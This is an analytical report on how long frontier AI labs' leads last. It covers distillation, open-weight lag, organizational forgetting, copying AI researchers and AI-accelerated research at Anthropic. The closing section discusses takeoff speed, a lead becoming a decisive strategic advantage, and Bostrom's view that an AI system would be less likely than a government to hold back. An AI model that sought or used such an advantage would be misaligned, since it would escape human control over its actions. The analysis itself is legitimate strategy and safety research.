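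When Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it published a nearly complete recipe, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights as well as the finished models. An outsider with enough chips can repeat the training, or change one step and see what happens. The recipe is worth copying, since Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. As with Tülu 3, good documentation replaces much of the skill that the original team needed. But the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and outsiders can learn little from it about what will break in a run many times larger.

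OpenAI's experience with GPT-4.5 suggests how work that once needed a large team's skill becomes a method that fewer people can follow. In a 2025 discussion of the project, its staff said that a handful of people could now retrain GPT-4. Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, summarizes the change as "far fewer people and greater stability". Those few people would have OpenAI's code and records and would know from the start that the plan works, so the remark doesn't show that a handful of outsiders could do the same. However, a thief with the right files could now get much of what once took a large team to produce.

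The same files would have been less useful for building the next model. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the system it had used for GPT-4. The larger run also exposed rare bugs. One, in a routine function for adding up numbers, produced wrong results without any error message, and engineers took a long time to find the cause. The fix for such a bug may be a few lines of code that could be worth a great deal to anyone with the same problem, but finding the bug takes skill, which a lab needs again for the next one.

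### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Followers often have less compute as well as less information. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In an April 2026 analysis, it examines whether developers like these could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs. Any of these would close the gap only if it helped the follower more than the leader.

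Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute can out-innovate the leaders. Richer labs can run more experiments and pay for more of the best researchers, and most of the biggest advances have come from them. Still, having less compute may push labs to use it more efficiently, and DeepSeek has produced some notable innovations.

Copying helps, but it takes time even if the follower learns everything at once. A new training run might last three months, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile. Leaders also copy from followers, especially those that publish their models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn everything they needed from other labs.

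Training on the leader's outputs (distillation) helps followers more than the leader, whose only stronger models to learn from are its own. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of them.

The savings from distillation are hard to measure. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the students needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. The sixfold saving in tokens for Olmo 3 is an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because the developers changed other things too. There is also indirect evidence from OpenAI's small models, which probably have several times fewer parameters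 than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch AI weakly guesses from this evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. The guess seems reasonable, though it relies on examples that measure savings in different units. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. A leader can also keep its best model private. And a follower that wants a broadly capable reasoning model probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself, which takes some of the skill that distillation seemed to make unnecessary.

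### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models show how well all these channels work together, because most of their developers have less compute than the closed labs and learn from them by every legal means, and perhaps by illegal ones. The 2026 estimates from Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI put open-weight models about four to eight months behind closed ones.

Benchmarks disagree partly because of simple arithmetic. The table compares R1 with a 7-billion-parameter student model, using scores reported by Epoch AI. MATH and AIME contain competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

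| Test | R1 | Student | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| AIME | 79.8% | 55.5% | 24.3 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | 71.5% | 49.1% | 22.4 | 1.0 |

The gap in log-odds (last column) is about the same on all three tests, although the raw scores make the student look nearly level with R1 on MATH and far behind on AIME. R1 had almost reached the maximum score on MATH, which left it little room to be ahead. A follower that reports its results on old tests will therefore look closer to the frontier than it is. Log-odds correct for this, but not for a developer training its model with particular tests in mind, or for abilities that no test covers.

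Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use benchmarks from each to try to avoid relying on old tests. They argue that the gap moves in cycles, in which a closed lab starts an era with a new kind of model and the others work out what it did and catch up. The time open developers took to match the first closed model of an era halved from each era to the next.

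The time open developers take to match the first closed model of an era has halved twice across three eras. This is the best evidence that methods now leak faster, but two halvings are a small sample, and the choice of models and tests is partly subjective. Closed labs have also usually released better models by the time an open developer matches that first one, so the catch-up time can halve while the distance to the newest model stays the same. Models that score well on tests may also be of little practical use. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, though they rate the newest open models much higher.

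Compute alone could produce most of the lag. At the rates Amodei gave CFR, spending grows tenfold a year and methods improve fourfold, so the field's effective compute grows fortyfold a year. A developer with the leader's methods and a tenth of its compute would trail by about seven and a half months. If distillation made that developer four times as efficient, it would trail by about three months. These rates are rough and date from early 2025, but the measured lags fall in or near that range, even though the calculation assumes the leader has no advantage in secrets or know-how. The lag of open-weight models is therefore weak evidence for either account, and comparing labs with similar amounts of compute would be more informative.

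## How long an organizational advantage lasts

A firm can lose its lead when rivals learn, but also when it forgets what it knows or when a change in the product turns its experience into a handicap. Studies of aircraft, cars and chipmaking equipment give a rough idea of how quickly organizational capital wears out.

### Forgetting how to build an airliner

Since the 1930s, engineers have used a rule of thumb that each doubling of the number of aircraft built cuts the labor and materials per plane by about 20%. If this experience never faded, both could only fall. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested this with Lockheed's records of the labor hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours per plane then rose to a second peak at plane 181, in March 1980.

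Benkard attributes most of the rise to forgetting. Orders varied so much that Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year. The company laid off workers in bad years and often couldn't rehire the same people later. Its union contract gave senior workers first claim on better jobs, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

In simplified form, Benkard measures experience as:

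Eₜ = 0.96 × Eₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here E is experience, counted in planes, and q is the number of planes finished in the previous month. If 96% of experience survives each month, 61% survives a year. Benkard also estimates that doubling experience cuts labor hours by 35–40%. By these figures, the first plane after a year without production would take about 40% more hours than the last one before the pause. A factory that finishes two planes a month would never have more than about 50 planes' worth of experience, even after building several hundred.

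Other explanations fit less well. Lockheed had a strike in late 1977, but few planes were in production then, and hours were still rising two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane would have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. The ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 planes but not the rest, and adding forgetting removes more than three-quarters of the remaining error. But Benkard had no data on who left, so the study can't separate the effect of departures from that of workers getting out of practice.

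Experience also carried over only partly to a new version of the same plane. In 1978 Lockheed began building an L-1011 with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and about 70% of what it had learned on the older versions applied to it. Benkard treats this as an upper limit on how much would carry over to a completely different aircraft.

AI labs share some of the conditions that caused Lockheed to lose production know-how. They carry out only a few very large training runs a year, their staff change jobs often, and each new model differs substantially from the last. But labs record much of what they learn in code, whereas aircraft workers' skills mostly leave when the workers do.

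### Learning that stays in the plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed production at a major carmaker's assembly plant. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge became part of the plant rather than staying with them. Levitt and colleagues find this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Similarly, if a worker at a brickworks notices that a kiln door leaks and the owner replaces the door, the improvement remains after the worker quits.

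When an engineer at an AI lab finds a bug, the fix goes into the code, and an automated test can stop anyone from reintroducing it. The engineer's sense of where to look for the next bug is harder to store. How fast a lab loses what it has learned therefore depends partly on how much of it the lab turns into code, tests and records. But anything stored in files is also easier to steal.

### When experience becomes a handicap

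Knowledge can stop being useful even if a firm doesn't forget it. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they fit together, which they call architectural knowledge. A maker of ceiling fans knows about motors and blades, and also how a motor affects a blade. Over time, architectural knowledge becomes part of the company's routines. The motor and blade teams meet weekly, engineers learn which information to ignore, and everyone tries the fixes that worked last time. These habits save effort until the company has to make a portable fan, whose parts are much the same but interact differently.

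Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. They collected data on every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four redesigns that kept most of the core technology, and a new entrant took the lead each time. The table shows shares of cumulative sales, adjusted for inflation.

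| Type of aligner | Leading firm | Share of the previous leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, under 1% |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The old leaders had usually invested heavily in the new type. Kasper, which sold about half of all contact aligners in 1973, was the first to offer a machine that could also work in proximity mode, with a small gap between the wafer and the mask that carries the pattern. The mechanism that sets this gap hardly matters during exposure in a contact aligner, but in a proximity aligner it has to hold the mask exactly parallel to the wafer. Kasper modified its old mechanism only slightly, and when customers complained about accuracy, it blamed their processing, which had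 usually been the cause before. Its engineers examined Canon's better machine and judged it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

Kasper also had other problems, including several changes of top management, and later explanations of a failure may oversimplify it. But GCA repeated Kasper's mistake. It dismissed the machine made by its successor, Nikon, as a copy, and its engineers, who were organized by component, had trouble working out why Nikon's machine was better. These firms had a great deal of organizational capital, and some of it led them to misjudge their competitors' machines.

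Google's early trouble with chatbots resembles another of Henderson and Clark's cases. RCA licensed its technology to Sony, then struggled to match the small transistor radios that Sony made with it. Similarly, Google invented the transformer and OpenAI then built the most popular product on it, although Google, unlike RCA, recovered.

The switch to reasoning models was a similar test, because it combined two things labs already had, language models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI made the change first and the other leading labs followed, although the history of aligners suggested that a newcomer would overtake OpenAI. One likely reason the leaders stayed ahead is that public tests showed at once that the new models were better, whereas Kasper judged Canon's machine by standards that suited contact aligners. Still, one transition is weak evidence that the leaders will survive the next.

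### Single firms and leading groups

Two large studies seem to disagree about how long the best firms stay ahead. *Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) examined 6,772 firms and found that only a small minority had superior economic performance, and that it very rarely lasted long. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) found that the most productive firms were pulling further ahead of other firms.

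Andrews and colleagues used company accounts from 24 countries and defined the frontier as the most productive 5% of firms in each industry. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker grew by about 2.8% a year at frontier manufacturers and 0.6% at other manufacturers. In services, it grew by 3.6% at frontier firms and 0.4% at the rest. Over 12 years, those differences would multiply the productivity ratio between the two groups by about 1.3 in manufacturing and nearly 1.5 in services. Higher markups explain less than a third of the divergence in services, so most of it seems to reflect a real difference in productivity.

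The findings are compatible because Andrews and colleagues reselected the top 5% of firms each year. In an industry of a hundred brickworks, five could take turns at being the best and pull away from the other 95 without any one of them having a lasting advantage. Andrews and colleagues report substantial turnover at the frontier, mostly among firms already in the most productive fifth, and a firm that drops out of the top 5% usually doesn't fall far.

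The studies also measure different things. Wiggins and Ruefli looked at financial results, and a firm can remain highly productive while its staff or customers capture the gains. Their study also came out too early to cover the 2000s, when catching up seems to have become harder. Andrews and colleagues estimate that the extra growth associated with each unit of distance from the frontier fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–14. Firms at the frontier also became more likely to stay there.

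The reason catching up slowed is less clear. The divergence was largest in information services, where a successful product costs almost nothing to replicate, as with AI models. It was also larger in industries where governments had done less to open markets to competition, so the difficulty of copying the knowledge may not fully explain the slowdown.

### A simple model of the gap

A lead can last either because followers catch up slowly or because the leader keeps adding to it quickly. Let g be the logarithm of the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's. Each year the leader improves by d more than the follower would without copying, and the follower closes a share f of the existing gap:

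yearly change in g = d − f × g

The gap grows when it is small, because the leader's new improvements outweigh the copying, and shrinks when it is large, because there is more to copy. It settles where improvement and copying balance, at g = d / f.

In the table, d is 0.2 and the whole field's efficiency triples each year. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured d or f for AI labs. The last column shows how long it would take for half the gap to close if the leader stopped making extra improvements.

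| f per year | Settled efficiency ratio | Follower's lag | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.11 | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 4 months | 17 months |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | 7 months | 28 months |

With the same leader, the gap can be about 10% or nearly a factor of two, depending only on how fast the follower learns. Factories seem to belong near the bottom of the table. Syverson found that plants keep 60–80% of their log advantage from one year to the next, which corresponds to an f between about 0.5 and 0.2. Andrews and colleagues estimate an equation of a similar form, and in this model a 30% fall in f would eventually raise an efficiency ratio of 1.95 to about 2.6.

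If the lead comes from know-how, f is low, so even a small d can sustain a lead of several months. If it comes from secrets, f is high on average but comes in jumps, so the gap may hardly change for months and then vanish when a file leaks. The lead can then last only if the leader finds new secrets quickly, which means a large d.

A measured lag therefore isn't enough to settle the dispute. Suppose the field's efficiency triples each year, a log gain of 1.1, and a follower stays four months behind, a log gap of 0.37. That gap fits an f of 2 with a d of 0.73, or an f of 0.3 with a d of 0.11. The follower makes about a third of the yearly gain by itself in the first case and nine-tenths in the second, and copies the rest. Someone with access to the follower's records could check which case is closer to the truth by tracing where its methods came from.

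In the model, fast copying also limits how long a lead can be. A follower that invents nothing and copies everything trails by 1/f years, or six months when f is 2. A one-year efficiency lead between labs would therefore be strong evidence against fast copying, but no current lead among the top labs is close to that long.

### Who has led since 2023

First place has changed often since GPT-4 held it for a year. The table lists some of the changes, using several rankings because no single one covers the whole period well. For May 2026, the table relies on Tech Brew's *The underdog era*, which described Anthropic's new model as the leader on nearly every major benchmark.

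| Date | Model in front | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Epoch AI's index |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | LMArena |
| August 2024 | Experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | LMArena |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | LMArena |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Most major benchmarks |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 169 | Epoch AI's index |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 174 | Epoch AI's index |
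| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), roughly tied with Fable 5.2 | Epoch AI's index |

Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 5 points, or more than four months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had matched its score. OpenAI can't have copied Anthropic's methods and trained a new model in eight days. The two labs had probably been close for months, and Anthropic released its model first, so the tie doesn't mean that f is very large.

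This can explain most changes of first place. The median stay at the top is about seven weeks, and the frontier normally rises by 2 points in that time. If two equally good labs take turns releasing models that are each 4 or 5 points better than the last, they will keep swapping places even though neither has a lasting lead. The turnover is therefore weak evidence of how fast labs learn from each other. Stronger evidence is that no lab has pulled away from the others since GPT-4, which suggests that d/f is small among the leaders.

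GPT-4's lead allows a very rough estimate of f. In March 2023, rivals' released models were about a year behind, and a year later Anthropic had drawn level. If OpenAI made no extra improvements during that year, an f of 0.3 would have left rivals nearly nine months behind, and an f of 2 would have left them less than two months behind. The actual result is closer to what an f of 2 predicts. But compute budgets were also growing quickly, and OpenAI was working on models it hadn't released, so the true f may have been well below 2.

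Labs have changed rank within the leading group much more often than new labs have entered it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have been at or near the front since 2024. xAI joined the group and then fell behind, and Meta came close to the top again in October 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Thinking Machines have not reached the leading group. Similarly, among ordinary firms, most turnover at the frontier involves firms that were already near it.

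The resemblance is incomplete, however, because the leading labs are not clearly widening their lead. Open-weight developers are still only months behind, and their lag in cyber capabilities seems to have shrunk. But if the whole field speeds up, the gap in efficiency can grow even while the lag in months stays constant. A seven-month lag is a 1.9-fold gap when efficiency triples each year and a 2.2-fold gap when it quadruples.

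Commercial rankings have changed as well. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as playing catch-up, despite its early lead with ChatGPT, because of Anthropic's rapid growth. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, compared with the $852 billion OpenAI reported in March. By October OpenAI again had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. A lab can have the best model without the best business, which is another reason to be careful when applying studies of profits to capability leads.

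### The prediction that the leaders would pull away

In spring 2023, TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck that Anthropic was showing investors. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In the deck, Anthropic reportedly also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

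In the simple model, the gap always settles if d is constant and f is above zero. For it to keep growing, the leader would need an advantage that increases with its lead. Suppose the leader's extra improvement each year is d + a × g instead of d, where g is the gap. The gap then settles at d / (f − a) if a is smaller than f, and never settles if a is larger. With d at 0.2, f at 0.3 and a at 0.2, it settles at 2, which makes the leader more than seven times as efficient as the follower.

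Money could supply such feedback, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. AI that speeds up AI research could supply it too. The deck expected the coming models to automate large parts of the economy, and Anthropic's annualized revenue did grow from $4 billion in July 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Tech Brew. But the feedback helps a leader pull away only if its rivals get less of it. OpenAI's revenue was running at an estimated $30–33 billion a year, and it had raised $122 billion in its latest round. Google and Meta could pay for their AI work with money from their other businesses.

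The prediction looks wrong so far if "anyone" included the other leading labs, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's November 2026 record almost at once. A narrower reading, that newcomers would be shut out while the existing leaders stayed close to one another, has held up better. Meta's recovery after Llama 4 doesn't fit that reading neatly, but it is little evidence about the chances of a startup without tens of billions of dollars a year to spend.

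The later cycles the deck referred to have barely begun, so even the broad version could still come true. But a lab about to pull away permanently should already have a growing lead, and none is visible in the public rankings. A lab could have such a lead in models it has not released. The deck was also written to persuade investors, who had more reason to invest billions of dollars at once if they believed latecomers would never catch up.

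## Whether know-how becomes copyable when AI does the research

The know-how account depends on the assumption that AI labs are hard to copy for the same reasons ordinary firms are. This was reasonable while people did nearly all of the labs' work. It becomes less reasonable as AI takes over that work, because anyone with the right files can copy an AI researcher exactly, which nobody has ever done with a firm.

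### Why the best firms don't multiply

A bacterium that feeds faster than its neighbors soon fills the dish with its descendants. A brickworks that is twice as productive as its neighbors doesn't fill the country with brickworks like itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) explains the difference with Price's equation, from evolutionary biology:

change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

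Fitness here means the number of offspring. A trait spreads if it is inherited and those who have it leave more offspring than average.

Suppose half of all brickworks let workers stop the kiln, and these start 1.5 times as many new brickworks as the others before the whole generation closes. If every new brickworks inherits its parent's practice, the share that let workers stop the kiln rises to 60% in one generation and 98% in ten. Now suppose only one in five inherits its parent's practice and the rest choose by tossing a coin. The share then never rises above about 52%.

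Genes are copied with about one error per 100 million DNA letters in each generation, so a gene that gives a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations. Yudkowsky estimates that companies have had at most ten generations, and much of a company's character comes from a few executives, who can't be copied. He concludes that complex business practices come mainly from people who designed them, and that bankruptcy adds only a little selection.

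Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same idea to explain lasting differences in efficiency between companies. Companies vary and markets select among them, but they can't replicate themselves, and a division that becomes a separate firm may lack whatever made its parent good. Branwen also notes that a bankruptcy teaches little, because it is one yes-or-no result for millions of decisions. Replication would get around this causal ambiguity, as it does for a bacterium, which passes on what works without anyone knowing why.

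One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that practices can also spread by imitation. Another replied that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control even after decades of promotion. The factory evidence supports both readers. Toyota and the Indian mill owners copied their own practices to other plants, while GM struggled for decades to copy Toyota. People who know a firm from the inside can therefore copy it fairly well, but everyone else copies it badly.

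### Firms made of copies

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that AI would remove this obstacle. It describes hypothetical companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. Such a company could copy its best engineer thousands of times, with the engineer's judgment and tacit knowledge intact. It could also copy a whole team that works well together, or put copies of one chief executive in every management job. Each copy could pass what it learned to all the others. Patel, who developed the idea with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

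If the idea is right, most of the barriers to copying get much lower. A rival that copied a whole team wouldn't need to know which of its practices mattered, and it would get all the practices that only work in combination at once. The copies would also start with the original team's experience, so the rival wouldn't have to spend years building it. And AI workers would have no piece rates to protect, unlike the Pakistani cutters who resisted a better tool.

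Patel concludes that intellectual property would become the essence of the firm. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it can't get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving records behind it without stealing them. If any firm can buy the equivalent of a top engineer by paying for compute, a firm's advantage has to come from models and data that others don't have. In this report's terms, organizational capital would turn into secrets that fill many disks, unlike the few lines of code Amodei describes.

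The argument is strongest for knowledge inside the AI. A lab also depends on its chips, its suppliers and the people who decide what to build, and a thief can't copy those. Patel also expects a new version of the old problem between managers and shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know almost nothing. A rival that copied the managers would have the same problem.

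### What AI already passes on

There is some evidence that AI can pass know-how from one worker to another. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who got an AI assistant that suggested replies. Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, report that the agents' productivity rose by 14% on average and that the least experienced gained most. The assistant may have given newcomers some of what their experienced colleagues know, but the same pattern would appear if it simply had general knowledge that novices lack.

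Beraja and Talamàs cite similar results for consultants, with AI raising the weaker half's performance by 43% and the top performers' by 17%. None of this work is as hard to learn as training a frontier model. But some of what a newcomer to a lab lacks is ordinary. An assistant that could search a new employer's files would probably have saved the former Merrill Lynch analyst most of those three days.

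Beraja and Talamàs also estimate what faster organizational learning could be worth to the whole economy. They imagine a technology that makes young firms as productive as they would become at maturity, and that screens out firms that would otherwise fail early. In their model, output is multiplied by

(y × ℓ)^(1 − ν)

where y is the size of mature workplaces relative to the average, ℓ is their relative lifespan and ν describes how output rises with a firm's size. American workplaces more than 46 years old are about 3 times as large as the average and can expect to last about 7 times as long. With ν at 0.75, output is multiplied by (3 × 7)^0.25, or about 2. If firms count as mature after only five years, output rises by 22%.

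These figures measure the value of the learning that AI might speed up, but the paper doesn't show that AI can speed it up that much. Only about a quarter of the gain comes from higher productivity, and the rest comes from firms lasting longer. Every firm in the model also gets the technology, so the model can't show who would lead. The gap between AI labs should narrow if the best research models are for sale, because newcomers can then learn faster, but it may widen if a lab keeps those models for itself.

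### How much of the research AI does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed measuring how much AI research AI does. According to the company's own figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A model leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

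Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. Claude isn't an ideal judge of its own importance, so the rise in graded automation since February is more informative than the exact level.

Other measures also show rapid change but are hard to translate into research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation group METR, argues that this increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

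### Know-how that fits in a file

When Anthropic built its index, a model could reconstruct thousands of tasks from logs and messages, which suggests that much of how a lab works is already written down. As AI does more of the work, more of the know-how will be in files. The table gives a rough judgment of how this might look in a lab where AI does most of the research, though no lab has reached that point.

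| Know-how | When people do the research | When AI does most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment about which experiments to run | In a few senior researchers' heads | Partly in the weights, partly in searchable records |
| What has failed before | In memories and incomplete notes | In full logs of agents' work |
| How to divide up a project | In habits that new staff pick up | In instructions to agents |
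| Willingness to report failure | In trust built up over years | In how the model was trained and checked |
| Fit with the lab's own chips | In code and engineers' experience | Mostly in code, which agents can adapt |

Almost everything in the right-hand column can be stolen. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one drive. Amodei has remarked that running a stolen model is easier than developing the next one. That was a good reason to doubt that theft could close a gap for long, but it is a weaker reason if the stolen model can do the research, because the thief can then use it to develop its successor.

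AI may also help labs find out why they succeed by letting them run controlled experiments on their own organization. A lab could give the same project to a hundred identical teams of agents, tell half to drop an experiment after two bad results and the other half to continue until five, and compare the outcomes. If one rule works better, the lab has reduced the causal ambiguity about its success, and it can write down the rule in a form that any rival could use. These tests would take a lot of compute for projects that last months, and a rule that suits one model may not suit the next.

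Theft would still have limits, because the stolen files would go out of date as the leader kept improving. The thief would also need enough chips to run many copies of the model and test their ideas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, which a thief would not get by stealing its weights.

### A lab that keeps its best researchers to itself

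The same change could widen a lead if the files stay secure. A lab can use its newest model for research months before selling it, and may never sell the version that is best at research, so rivals would be doing their research with older models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's attempt to measure how much AI has sped up Anthropic. METR staff spent over eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They are confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and guess that about 80% of it is due to AI.

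The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The index includes unreleased models, which affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

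Readers can't check most of METR's case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what limits it. If Anthropic is right that a few pages of such facts would help its rivals, part of its lead still consists of secrets in the ordinary sense. But a company loses little by redacting too much, so the redactions are only weak evidence that the facts would help rivals.

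A doubling of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Methods in turn depend on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments, which she combines as:

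rate of improvement in methods = √(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, labor has to rise fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it. Cotra raises her estimate to account for good ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at about ten times, with great uncertainty. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

The same formula suggests that compute will matter more once AI does the research. Suppose a rival has equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's compute. If the researchers are human and the rival has as many as the leader, its methods improve 32% as fast (√(1 × 0.1)). If they are AI, the rival can run only a tenth as many, and its methods improve 10% as fast (√(0.1 × 0.1)). The square root is a simplifying assumption, but the rival would also fall further behind under any other formula in which both labor and experiments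 matter. A rival with few chips that stole the leader's AI researcher would therefore gain much less from it than the leader does.

If two labs started level in October 2025 and only one doubled its pace, the other would be a full year of ordinary progress behind by October 2026, unless it copied something. In the simple model of the gap, the lag would settle at half a year of ordinary progress for a follower with an f of 2, and at two years for one with an f of 0.5. No such gap has appeared in public. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's November record within eight days, so it has probably sped up as well or learned a good deal from others. Mowshowitz thinks METR's result fits what both companies have been saying about themselves.

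AI also isn't yet doing the work where a lab's know-how probably matters most. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. For those parts, a lab still relies on skilled people, as many other firms do.

### What Anthropic has told investors

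On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before they first sell shares to the public. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI develop its own successors. The company also claims that its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't get there. Its 2023 pitch deck made a similar prediction that the leaders would pull away, but Anthropic now presents falling behind as a risk to itself.

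An amended version a week later was more specific. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) quotes Anthropic admitting that it has failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and may do so again. The company also said it might soon reach the point that its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On November 10 it said it had reached that point, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. METR had already argued in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold.

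A company selling shares has a reason to make its technology sound powerful, as IT之家 notes, and a legal reason to list every risk it can think of. The admission about missed increases is more convincing than the rest because it is slightly embarrassing. It suggests that a lab may not know how large its own lead is, and outsiders who see only released models know even less.

### Lead length and takeoff speed

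In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether a leading lab could dominate its rivals depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Gaps of a few months to a few years are common in races for important technologies. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, a leader that is a few months ahead will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

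A fast takeoff would also turn the same lag into a much larger efficiency gap. If efficiency tripled every month instead of every year, the leader would be 27 times as efficient as a lab three months behind, instead of 1.3 times. A lead that looks trivial today could therefore become a decisive strategic advantage.

Such an advantage doesn't determine what its holder will do. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom thought an AI system would be less likely to hold back than a human government. The system's chance of success would also depend on factories, armies and other governments, which an efficiency ratio doesn't measure.

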